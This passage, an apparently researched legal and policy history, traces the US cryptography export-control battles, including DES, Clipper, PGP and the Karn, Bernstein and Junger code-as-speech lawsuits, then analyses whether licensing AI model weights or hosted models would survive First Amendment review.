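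The Electronic Frontier Foundation accused these officials of lying or incompetence. The officials had talked only about general-purpose computers, which run DES slowly, and had not mentioned custom chips. The NSA certainly knew that custom chips were faster. But Crowell was speaking about what the police could do. The censor removed the sentence after his remark, so the public transcript doesn't show whether he told the committee what his own agency could do.

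After the 1998 demonstration, Reinsch called the test "reasonably artificial" because the contestants had only one message to break and, he believed, knew it was in English. He said the FBI would want to read a long stream of traffic as it arrived, in an unknown language, and that the traffic might contain pictures as well as words. He also argued that businesses need not worry about 56-bit products if breaking one message took 56 hours on equipment that most people would never own.

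Reinsch was right about the FBI, because a machine that needs days to find each key cannot keep up with a wiretap in which every call uses a new one. His reassurance to businesses was much weaker, because a trade secret may be valuable for years and a competitor could afford a $250,000 machine. He conceded that the time and cost were falling quickly and that the demonstration would speed up the move to 128-bit products. He and his colleagues had to defend two positions that were hard to reconcile: that 56 bits were enough to protect American companies, and that the police needed help to read 56-bit messages.

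### Why the policy gave way

Two months after the demonstration, on September 16, 1998, Vice President Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration issued the export licenses. According to its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), the rule that followed on December 31 allowed 56-bit exports to users worldwide, and keys of 128 bits or more for banks, medical organizations and online merchants in selected countries. Diffie and Landau called the change too little, too late, because customers now wanted 128 bits and stronger encryption cost no more to build or run.

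Electronic commerce increased the demand for encryption. Banks were the main buyers when the government exempted them, but by the late 1990s any shop with a website needed to protect payments, so an exemption for finance no longer covered most customers. Foreign software companies were willing to serve the buyers that American companies had to turn away. Programmers in many countries were also writing open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and change. If an American open-source program left the country without encryption, a foreign programmer could add it, and there was no manufacturer for the government to license.

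The administration tried to get other countries to adopt similar limits. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, to exempt mass-market encryption from the controls only if its keys were no longer than 64 bits. Each country still decided how to apply the controls. In 1999 a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, a network through which the United States and its English-speaking allies intercepted commercial communications. Afterward, European governments that had been divided over encryption agreed that they needed protection from American eavesdropping.

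Members of Congress had been introducing bills to loosen the controls since 1996, but none had enough votes to override the president's threatened veto. In 1999, however, the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a vote. On September 16, 1999, Vice President Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes by regulation. He was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley, which disliked the controls. By acting first, the administration kept the power to tighten the rules again without asking Congress.

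The intelligence agencies had also become less insistent on export controls. Diffie and Landau traced this to how the government defended its policy in public. It preferred to talk about terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles because it didn't want to discuss spying on friendly countries. Its proposals therefore came to suit police with a court order against one suspect, and did little for an agency scanning foreign traffic in bulk. The military wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies had little incentive to put strong encryption in software they could not export.

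The order of events suggests that Congress determined when the policy changed, and that so many members supported the bill because of commercial interests and foreign competition. The key-breaking demonstrations probably mattered most in 1998, when they made the 56-bit offer look worthless, though no official said so. The lawsuits over encryption code added to the pressure.

### The rules of January 14, 2000

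The Bureau of Export Administration's 2000 regulation, *Revisions to Encryption Items*, largely abandoned key length as the test for export. After a technical review, a company could export encryption of any strength to foreign individuals, businesses and other private users without a license. Countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained off limits. If the government did not respond to a request for review within thirty days, the company could generally ship the product.

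The rule let foreign governments buy "retail" products without a license. These products were widely sold, not customized for each buyer and not designed to protect communications networks. Other products still generally needed a license for government customers. Diffie and Landau called this a clever compromise, because national communication systems were the main target of American interception. People who published source code free of charge on the Internet only had to notify the government.

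In June 2000 the European Union ended export controls on encryption among its members and with close partners, which again put American companies at a disadvantage. The White House responded on July 17 by announcing that these companies could sell to the EU and eight other countries without waiting for the review to finish, and that government customers there would be treated like any others.

### Duties that remain

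The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, still regulates encryption exports. Most products qualify for an exception from licensing, but for some types the company must ask BIS to classify the product and wait thirty days. Companies must also report certain sales twice a year. They can classify many other products themselves and report the classifications once a year, as BIS's *Annual self-classification* page explains. A company that lengthens the key in a product BIS has already classified must tell the government before it exports the new version.

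In 2021 BIS dropped the annual report for most mass-market encryption products, according to law firm Thompson Hine's summary *BIS Eliminates Most Mass Market Encryption Reporting Obligations*. BIS also stopped requiring people who publish encryption source code to notify it by email. The legal alert *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* notes an exception for "non-standard cryptography", so a programmer who posts code for an unpublished cipher that no standards body has adopted must still notify the government.

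## How researchers and companies resisted

In the late 1970s a few dozen researchers opposed government control of cryptography. By the mid-1990s software companies, civil liberties groups and tens of thousands of Internet users had joined them. These opponents disagreed about how far to cooperate with the government, and some fought each other.

### From a few academics to a movement

When Hellman took up cryptography, his colleagues told him he was crazy, because the NSA had a budget in the billions and a long head start, and he could hardly hope to discover anything it didn't know. He told the interviewer Peterman, in *Turing Award Winner*, that he did not care, because businesses could not use what the NSA knew. NSA staff who met him at conferences tried to hire him as a consultant. He said he would accept only if he could go on publishing independently. They refused, so he owed the agency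 no secrecy when the dispute began.

The researchers had no association until 1982, when David Chaum organized a conference called Crypto '82 at Santa Barbara, California. Some attendees wanted to coordinate the many meetings on the subject, according to Kahn's conference report in *Accounts of IACR Formation*. They set up the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) to schedule conferences and publish a bulletin. Its seven-member organizing committee consisted of Chaum, who was the only professor, Kahn, who was a historian, four company employees, and one employee of Sandia, a government weapons laboratory. The association helped sponsor a conference in Italy in March 1983, and researchers from Britain, Sweden and West Germany soon joined its board. Regular meetings in several countries made it harder to control the field by pressuring a few Americans, though the founders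 had not set up the association to fight the government.

Businesses and civil liberties groups joined the dispute in the mid-1980s. In September 1984 President Reagan put the Defense Department in charge of protecting sensitive but unclassified information on computers. The American Civil Liberties Union and Mead Data Central, a company that sold access to databases, objected. Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The House report on the bill, which Landau and colleagues quoted, said that the NSA had tried to stop academic work on cryptography or to control it through funding and reviews of papers. The researchers' earlier disputes thus became part of the case for making a civilian agency responsible for civilian standards.

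Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also became prominent in the 1990s. The cypherpunks were programmers and privacy activists who shared a mailing list and met in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many of them preferred to write and spread encryption software rather than lobby for better laws.

### Publishing and the press

Researchers first resisted by continuing to publish and lecture. After Meyer's letter of 1977, the MIT group stopped distributing its paper on RSA while lawyers reviewed the matter, then resumed. At Cornell, Hellman told the audience that he was speaking in place of his students on a lawyer's advice, and asked the audience to treat his words, "in every way but legally", as the students' own. The researchers made publication normal by continuing to publish, although they had no court ruling in their favor.

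Newspapers helped the researchers. Corrigan-Gibbs wrote that the academics learned they could win the argument if they had it in public, because reporters found them more sympathetic than a secretive agency. Hellman recalled editorials supporting him in the *New York Times* and several other publications. Journalists also had their own reason to oppose government review of what people publish.

Publicity helped less in the campaign against the 56-bit key. Hellman and Diffie first treated the key's length as a technical mistake and wrote to the Bureau of Standards about it. After about six months, members of the engineers' standards committees told Hellman that his problem was political and that he would have to go to the newspapers and Congress. He did, but the key stayed at 56 bits. The researchers could go on publishing as long as the government left them alone, but to get a longer key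 they needed it to reverse a decision.

### The campaign against Clipper

Nearly all the opponents of the controls united against the Clipper chip. Diffie testified against it before a House committee in May 1993, and the EFF circulated his statement. In January 1994 about forty people signed a letter to President Clinton organized by CPSR (1994). The signers included Diffie, Hellman, Merkle, Rivest, Davida and Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security. They objected that agencies concerned mainly with surveillance had developed Clipper in secret. They also doubted that it would stay voluntary, because the government's influence in the market made competing standards unlikely to survive.

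CPSR then collected signatures over the Internet for a petition against Clipper. *Clipper Petition Passes 10,000* (Banisar, 1994) reported that more than 10,000 people signed in two weeks. *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (CPSR, 1994) reported more than 47,000 signatures by April 29. The signers came from more than 1,300 companies and 850 colleges and universities, and nearly a thousand came from government and military sites. They signed as individuals, so the list does not show what their employers thought. CPSR also cited a Time/CNN poll in which 80 percent of the public opposed Clipper.

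The administration did not withdraw the plan. NIST adopted Clipper as a standard in February, after the letter and before CPSR delivered the petition. The signers' forecast about the market was wrong, since hardly anyone bought Clipper and its competitors survived. The campaign may have put off some customers, but Clipper's design was reason enough not to buy it.

Opponents did better in Congress when large companies had money at stake. In 1992 the FBI proposed a law to make telephone and computer networks easier to tap. AT&T, Digital Equipment, Lotus, Microsoft and Sun opposed it, partly because they expected to pay for the changes, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation helped coordinate their opposition. No member of Congress would sponsor the bill. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility sued for the FBI's records and obtained no evidence that technical problems had stopped any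 wiretap as of December 1992. In 1994 the FBI proposed a narrower bill that covered only telephone companies and other common carriers and offered $500 million toward their costs. Congress passed a version of it that year. AT&T, which had opposed the 1992 proposal, had meanwhile cooperated with the government on another issue by agreeing to sell Clipper telephones.

### PGP

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), the program that caused the government the most trouble. PGP let people encrypt their email on ordinary personal computers. It encrypted each message with a fast conventional cipher and used RSA to send the recipient the key.

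Zimmermann had been working on PGP on and off since 1986, but he hurried to finish it in 1991 because of a provision in a Senate anti-crime bill, S. 266. The provision expressed the "sense of Congress" that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed. This statement of opinion would have imposed no legal duty, although the journalist Garfinkel wrote in *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann* that it would have outlawed encryption the FBI couldn't break. Still, Zimmermann reasonably took it as a sign of what might follow. He missed five mortgage payments while writing the program. In the *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995) about PGP's source code, he explained that he gave the program away so that the government could not suppress it later. The provision failed soon after he released PGP, following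 protests from civil liberties groups.

On June 5, 1991, Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends. Allan Hoeltje posted it on Peacenet, a network for political activists, and Kelly Goen posted it to Usenet and many bulletin boards. Zimmermann asked Goen to mark the Usenet copy "US only". In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) wrote that he hadn't known Usenet would ignore the label and distribute the program worldwide, but he also described Peacenet as open to activists everywhere. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world but could not say so during the criminal investigation, because it would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. He may have misunderstood Usenet and still hoped that the program would spread abroad.

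The first version of PGP was weak because Zimmermann had designed its conventional cipher himself, and it was insecure. But he had released the source code, so other programmers could fix it. Volunteers from several countries replaced the cipher with a better one and translated the program into about ten languages. They released PGP 2.0 in September 1992. The new version also had a fuller answer to Boak's old objection that an impostor could supply a false public key. Users could vouch for each other's keys, and each could decide whose word to trust.

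PGP's first legal trouble came from RSA Data Security, which held the rights to the RSA patent and also opposed the NSA. The company demanded that universities and online services remove the program. Zimmermann promised to stop distributing it, but in March 1993 he took Garfinkel to a hotel room in California, where another man handed over a disk with PGP on it. The patent dispute was settled when Zimmermann replaced his own RSA routines with a free version that RSA Data Security allowed for noncommercial use. MIT then distributed PGP inside the United States.

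### The customs investigation

U.S. Customs took an interest soon after PGP 2.0 appeared, and federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating Zimmermann for violating the Arms Export Control Act. His lawyers donated hundreds of hours. CPSR, the EFF, the ACLU and the newly formed Electronic Privacy Information Center gave money, legal help and publicity, and people around the world contributed to a defense fund. Zimmermann left Hal Finney, who had worked on PGP 2.0, out of his book's acknowledgments because Finney was American and prosecutors could easily have reached him.

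On January 11, 1996, the U.S. attorney in San Jose announced that he would not prosecute anyone for posting PGP to Usenet. He gave no reason. Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested several in *News Release*. Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or the government might have feared that a court would rule that posting software on an American computer was not an export, or would strike down the export law itself. William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, warned people not to conclude that "the Internet is now free for export" (McCullagh, 1996). Garfinkel told AP (1996) that the government wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial but keep everyone scared. As with Hellman in 1977, officials avoided the risk of losing in court and kept a rule they could still threaten to use.

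The investigation did not slow PGP's spread, and Zimmermann believed it made the program more popular. He also recalled a 2004 conversation with Robert Morris, a former Bell Labs scientist who had by then retired from the NSA. Morris told him the agency had worried most about the source code, because it would teach many people to write strong encryption software. This account is secondhand, but it fits the NSA's earlier fear of open research.

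### Printing the code

PGP was already available abroad, but only in copies that might have been exported illegally, which made cautious users and companies reluctant to use it. Zimmermann's supporters therefore decided to export the code in print. The State Department had already removed Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a book containing source code, from the Munitions List. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book that people could scan back into a computer. Zimmermann asked the State Department for the same ruling and expected officials to find it politically difficult to ban a book.

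Booksellers sold the book without waiting for the answer. In September 1995, Hortmann reported in *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995) that his students at the University of Bremen in Germany had scanned a copy of the book. He was keeping all the images and intermediate files to prove that the code came from the book and not from an illegal download. He was still checking whether German law would let him publish the result.

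When the Commerce Department took over export controls on commercial encryption at the end of 1996, its rules exempted printed source code. The license for PGP 5.0, reproduced in the OpenBSD Handbook, cited this exemption. In June 1997 Zimmermann's company, PGP Inc., published that version's code in twelve volumes. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, the Norwegian activist Ståle Schumacher and others had the 6,000 pages brought to Norway and scanned. Green (1997) appealed for help on the cypherpunks' list, explaining that volunteers outside the United States each proofread about 100 pages with a program that used an error-correcting code to find mistakes. Financial Cryptography (2008) estimated that the work took more than 70 people and 1,000 hours. The group posted the code at the University of Oslo that August, although an unlicensed copy had already appeared in the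 Netherlands.

Schumacher said that PGP Inc. had no part in the project. But in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Hoffman (2020) recalled that while he was a manager at the company he secretly packed a box of the books and gave it to Green at a cypherpunks meeting, and that Green shipped it. The Commerce Department questioned the company's lawyer, who told the programmers to keep backups at home in case the FBI raided the office. Two weeks later an official told him that selling a book was legal. Hoffman thought this led the government to take encryption off the Munitions List, but President Clinton had already done that in 1996. Press coverage that August did not make clear whether any court had approved the method, according to IEEE's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*.

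The scanning gave foreign programmers a version of the code whose origin they could defend, although they could have copied the same code from the Dutch site in minutes. It also embarrassed the government by showing that the same text needed a license on a disk but not on paper, a contrast that mattered in the lawsuits over encryption code. Some companies, such as C2Net, avoided the problem by hiring programmers abroad, so that they had no American code to export.

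Zimmermann credited the controversy over PGP with eventually ending the export restrictions. Ian Grigg, quoted in Muffett's *The PGPi scanning project*, called the government's retreat a tactical withdrawal and thought the cypherpunks had lost. Commercial pressure on Congress explains the timing of the retreat better than PGP does, but PGP had shown much earlier that the rules could not keep free software from leaving the country.

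### A divided field

Cryptographers disagreed about government control, and one who opposed the government on one issue might cooperate with it on another. Denning, who backed key escrow, had been the IACR's first president. Four of the directors who served with her, Chaum, Diffie, Ingemar Ingemarsson and Rivest, signed the letter against Clipper. Rivest still cooperated with the NSA on research, as his university routinely sent the agency its cryptography results. Davida refused any restraint on research and also opposed Clipper. In 1994 Denning and Diffie sat on a panel with officials from the NSA and the Justice Department. The panel described the arguments over Clipper but took no position on it.

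The NSA sometimes took the researchers' side. Landau (1988) reported that the agency had apparently helped lift the secrecy order on the Fiat–Shamir identification scheme, and Shamir thanked it publicly. By 1994 Landau and colleagues found that academics no longer felt imposed on by the NSA's voluntary review of their papers, although some had withheld work at the agency's request. Researchers could therefore accept the review and still campaign against Clipper, which would have affected everyone who used a telephone.

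### Hellman's second thoughts

Hellman came to distrust his own motives for fighting the NSA. In January 1976 two NSA employees met with him in California to discuss the Data Encryption Standard. They told him he was wrong that the key was too short, but that he would gravely harm national security if he kept talking about it. He took this to mean he was right, and said one of them later more or less admitted it.

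Soon afterward, Martin Hellman sat at home one night trying to decide whether to go public. He told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in *Interview with Martin Hellman*, that a thought came to him: "Forget about what's right." The thought was that he had a tiger by the tail and would never have more influence on society. At the time, he believed he had put it aside. He reasoned that speaking out served national security, because the United States was the most computerized country in the world and had the most to lose from weak encryption.

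In 1981 Hellman watched *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb. They had joined the project to beat Nazi Germany, but could not explain why they kept working after Germany's defeat. Hellman thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it, and he recognized that he had done the same. He had exaggerated every argument on his side and tried to discredit the NSA's, even the valid ones. He said nothing the agency could have told him would have changed his mind.

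He still thought publishing was right and that he would do most of the same things again, but without casting the NSA as the villain. He criticized how he had made the decision. He was right that the key was too short, but he could have fooled himself just as easily about a discovery as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

He later tried to correct for this bias. When he was angry with RSA Data Security over patents, he let Stanford's licensing director decide whether to join another company in a legal fight, because the director shared his financial interest but not his anger. Before joining the National Research Council's committee in the 1990s, he imagined that he alone would set export policy. This made him worry much more about terrorists and criminals, because he could no longer leave them to the NSA and the FBI. He still concluded that the government should loosen export controls.

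### What made resistance possible

In 1977 the field was so small that Hellman's audience at Cornell immediately understood why he was giving his students' talks. He had tenure and Stanford's backing. By the 1990s there were too many opponents of the controls for them all to know each other, but they could organize over the Internet. Zimmermann had no university post and relied on donated legal work.

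The cause was also easy for outsiders to understand. Many people wanted private conversations, companies wanted to sell secure products, and reporters saw that a government able to prosecute someone for posting a program might one day prosecute reporters for publishing news online. When Corrigan-Gibbs asked why nuclear scientists had not resisted secrecy similarly, Hellman said it was hard to argue that civilians needed to know how to build nuclear weapons, whereas businesses plainly needed encryption.

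Cryptographers never adopted a general rule of their own about what to withhold. The voluntary review was set up at the NSA's request, and most of the restraint before and after it came from individuals who agreed not to publish something. Cryptographers had a professional reason to prefer openness, because they judge a cipher by how well it withstands other experts' attempts to break it. Zimmermann's homemade cipher did not withstand such attempts, and he then chose ciphers that had held up under the most review.

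Hellman thought researchers should delay publishing some discoveries. If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, he said, it would be unethical simply to publish it, because it would expose everyone who relied on RSA. Responsible researchers who find such a flaw often warn the people affected and wait to publish until those people have changed their systems. This kind of delay protects people who use encryption, whereas the NSA had wanted to protect its own ability to break it. But Hellman had no good answer for a system as widely used as RSA, because there would be too many people to warn.

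## Lawsuits over code as speech, and what they imply for model weights

Three lawsuits in the 1990s tested the Justice Department's 1978 view that the export rules violated the First Amendment. The network engineer Philip Karn, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, and the law professor Peter Junger each wanted to send encryption source code abroad or post it online without a license. Their cases are the closest precedents for whether the government may require a license to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work.

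### What courts require of a license to speak

Judge Betty Fletcher summarized the law on prior restraint in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Courts distrust licenses for speech because people censor themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office, and because outsiders can't easily tell when an official has refused a license for a bad reason. A licensing rule therefore needs clear standards, since a vague one such as "in the public interest" lets officials refuse anything.

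The rule also needs the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case: a short, fixed deadline, prompt court review, and a requirement that the government bring the case to court and prove it. Judges disagree about whether the government must always be the one to bring the case.

Even without these safeguards, the government may stop a publication that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. That standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret Defense Department study. The government did not claim that Bernstein's code met that standard.

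Courts are more lenient toward a law that restricts speech only as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Under the O'Brien test, such a law must serve an important interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The test is named after a man who burned his draft card in protest and lost in the Supreme Court in 1968. A law aimed at particular ideas or subjects has to pass a much stricter test. In all three encryption cases, the government argued that it cared only about what the code did.

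### Karn's book and disk

In February 1994, Karn asked the State Department whether *Applied Cryptography* needed an export license. He chose the book because it was widely available and printed the code of several strong ciphers. In less than three weeks, the department ruled that the book needed no license. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a defense article and rejected his last appeal in June 1995.

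Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department put on the Munitions List, which left only Karn's constitutional claims. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code. He applied the O'Brien test because the government restricted the disk to keep foreigners from hiding their messages, not because it disliked any idea in the code.

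Karn argued that the restriction was pointless because foreigners could already get the same ciphers from the book or the Internet. Richey replied that Karn was disagreeing with the president's foreign policy, which Richey would not examine. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn had conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use than the disk. A court could therefore treat code as speech and still uphold the restriction without asking whether it worked.

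No higher court ruled on Richey's reasoning. While the appeal was pending, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, and the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Karn v. Department of State* because the rules had changed. After the January 2000 rules allowed export of the code on the disk, Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot. Karn (2000) wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that he had gotten everything he wanted for practical purposes, though winning in court would have been more satisfying.

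### Bernstein's Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a string from which nobody can feasibly recover it. He thought this distinction was absurd and wrote a program, Snuffle, to show how easily someone could build a cipher around a hash function. He described the method in a paper, in less than four pages of source code, and in English instructions that restated the code. The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

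The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license for all three. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said that its rules did not cover the paper after all. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California then ruled for him three times. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules, partly because they treated encryption more strictly than other software.

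On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision two to one. Under the Commerce rules, officials could refuse any license they found inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a standard Fletcher considered hardly any limit. They had ninety days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the president. An applicant who was refused could not go to court and could only appeal within the department, which had to answer within "a reasonable time".

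These defects mattered only if source code was a form of expression. Fletcher relied on cryptographers' statements that source code describes a method more exactly than English does and lets colleagues test the method by running the code. She compared source code to mathematicians' equations. The government answered that source code, unlike a recipe, can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer can't run it until another program translates it into object code. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech.

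Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow and did not hold that all software is expressive. She gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not include any and the court had no evidence that cryptographers used it to communicate. She also distinguished controls on encryption products from attempts to stop the spread of scientific ideas, which she thought the First Amendment protects most strongly.

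Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He regarded exporting encryption source code as conduct rather than speech, because most people who obtain the code want to protect their messages and cannot read it. He thought Bernstein could defend his own academic work but should not be able to overturn the rules for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, whose vote gave Fletcher a majority, wrote that Nelson's view of the code's function was valid and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

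The full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and its September 30 order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew Fletcher's opinion less than five months after she issued it. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, and in April the appeals court returned the case to Patel.

Bernstein still found the new rules too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, Justice Department attorney Anthony Coppolino promised that the government would not enforce several parts of them, for example against researchers who changed an algorithm while collaborating at a conference. Patel dismissed the case in 2003. According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), she relied on these promises and wrote that Bernstein could return if the government threatened him over a specific activity. The Civil Rights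 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records the outcome as a judgment for the government because he lacked standing to sue. Bernstein had won all four rulings on whether the earlier rules were constitutional, but the case left no appeals court precedent.

### Junger's website

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him its controls covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a license for an electronic copy. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, calling encryption source code "inherently functional".

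The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that decision. Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. But he said courts should consider what code does when they decide whether the government's reasons for a restriction are good enough. The government would have to show that the harm it feared was real and that the rule would reduce it. Richey had refused to require such proof from the government in Karn's case.

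Martin did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. He returned the case to the district court to consider the January 2000 rules, which had appeared after the appeal was argued. *Junger* became the leading precedent because it was never withdrawn, although Bernstein's earlier victories had gone further. The Supreme Court did not rule in any of the three cases.

### Regulating what code does

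Courts have since often accepted that code can be speech but upheld regulation of it anyway. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court treated copyright law's ban on such programs as aimed at what the programs do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists several similar decisions. In 2008, for example, a defendant charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but a federal judge in Arizona let the prosecution continue.

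*Corley* contradicts Fletcher's reasoning less directly than it may seem to. In that case a judge enforced a prohibition against the publisher, whereas Bernstein had to ask an official for permission and could not appeal to a court. Fletcher held that a licensing scheme needs safeguards whatever the government's purpose, and even Nelson agreed that purpose was irrelevant to that question.

The latest dispute is over digital files for making guns on a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people without a gun manufacturer's license. Defense Distributed, which publishes them, sued. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's complaint in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but said the company had failed to plead any "indicia of expressiveness"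 (quoted in Bearing Arms, 2026). According to *Challenge To 3D-Printed Gun Law Fails, 3rd Circ. Rules* (Capriel, 2026), the court held that purely functional code has no First Amendment protection.

Martin had treated source code in general as protected and left what the code does to a later step in the analysis. The Third Circuit required Defense Distributed to show first that its particular files expressed something. This approach would be harder for an AI company defending its weights, because the company might lose before the government had to justify the restriction. The court refused a rehearing in April. Defense Distributed then asked the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code, and by late August the justices had not said whether they would take the case.

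### Papers and source code in AI

An AI developer can publish a paper about a model, the source code that trains or runs it, or its weights. It can also keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model over the Internet. A government might restrict any of these four, and the June 2026 export order against two models has made the legal differences between them more pressing.

Alex Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined two policies they consider sound: classifying dangerous AI research and requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model. They wanted rules that would survive in court, which makes their concessions to the other side somewhat more credible.

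Mark and Scher concede the most about research papers. A ban on publishing AI research would be what they call a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The nearest precedent in the government's favor is the 1979 order against *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, which no appeals court reviewed. The danger of nuclear weapons was also plain by then, whereas they found no clear precedent for stopping publication because of a speculative risk, even extinction. Bernstein's case supports them, since the State Department stopped claiming control over his paper soon after he sued.

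Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably also protects the algorithms that train and run models, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with each other and learn many of them in graduate courses. They suggest that a company's code may get less protection than a professor's. This argument seems more persuasive for code that a company keeps as a trade secret, because a company that publishes its code for other engineers is doing much the same as Bernstein did.

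### Does anyone read weights?

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because people do not use them to express ideas to each other or discuss them one number at a time. Since weights instruct a machine, they compare them to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit found unprotected in *Bernstein*. The comparison may be sound, but Judge Fletcher's opinion left open whether object code is protected. Mark and Scher also write that the government withdrew the case, but it was the court that withdrew the opinion.

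Mark and Scher themselves set out the main argument on the other side, which is that a language model's function is to express things. An architect can separate a skyscraper's structure from its decoration, but nobody can separate a language model's functional parts from the parts that produce language. *Junger* supports this argument because Martin held that a medium does not lose its protection by having a function. Fletcher's remark that source code lets other scientists test an idea by running it also helps, because researchers who release a model's weights let others check their paper's claims by running the model.

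These rulings are hard to extend to model weights because in both cases the judges had evidence that people read the code. Snuffle fit on four pages. A model with a trillion weights, printed at 5,000 numbers a page, would fill 200 million pages, and no group of specialists reads weights the way musicians read a score. Researchers study weights with software and may learn a great deal about how a model works, but that does not make the weights a message, any more than a geologist's learning from a rock makes the rock a message. Running a model to test a claim is also useful to science, but so is running a laboratory instrument, and the government can require a license to export one.

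The argument that a model's function is expressive applies to its output, which people read. They therefore have a reason to object to a restriction on weights that keeps them from producing or receiving text, but this does not make the weights themselves speech.

A developer might do better by claiming that releasing the weights is itself expressive. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political point about the export rules, and someone could release a model's weights to protest a licensing law. As in O'Brien's case, a court would consider the First Amendment claim but could still uphold the restriction if the government had an important reason unrelated to the protest. How much proof the government needed could depend on whether the judge followed Martin, who wanted evidence of real harm, or Richey, who deferred to the president.

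### Access to a hosted model

Customers of a hosted model receive neither its code nor its weights, so the encryption cases apply to it less directly. But customers write requests and read the answers, so restricting their access is closer to restricting ordinary speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that users produce with a model as the users' own speech, without treating the model as a speaker. The Supreme Court has also recognized a right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda.

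They analyze licenses for hosted access together with licenses for releasing weights. If the First Amendment applies, they think a licensing scheme could survive with clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and the burden of proof on the government. A scheme that ignored what a model wrote might not need all of these safeguards. But a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon has to examine what the model writes, so a court might apply the stricter scrutiny given to laws aimed at particular subjects.

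Mark and Scher think the government could pass even that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. The decision helps show that preventing future harm can justify restricting speech. But it concerned a criminal law, so it does not exempt a licensing office from deadlines or court review.

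The government can also restrict access to a hosted model more precisely than access to downloadable weights. The operator of a hosted model can block one customer or refuse one kind of request, while someone who has downloaded the weights can use them for anything. A total ban on hosting a model would therefore be harder to defend as no broader than necessary. For weights, the government could more plausibly argue that only stopping the release would work.

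Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech, but they advise lawmakers to assume that courts will strongly protect AI models. If lawmakers copied the 1990s export rules and a court ruled that weights are speech, their rules could fail for the reasons Fletcher gave. Safeguards would reduce that risk, but a short deadline could force officials to decide before they had finished testing a model.

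## What the controls achieved and what they cost

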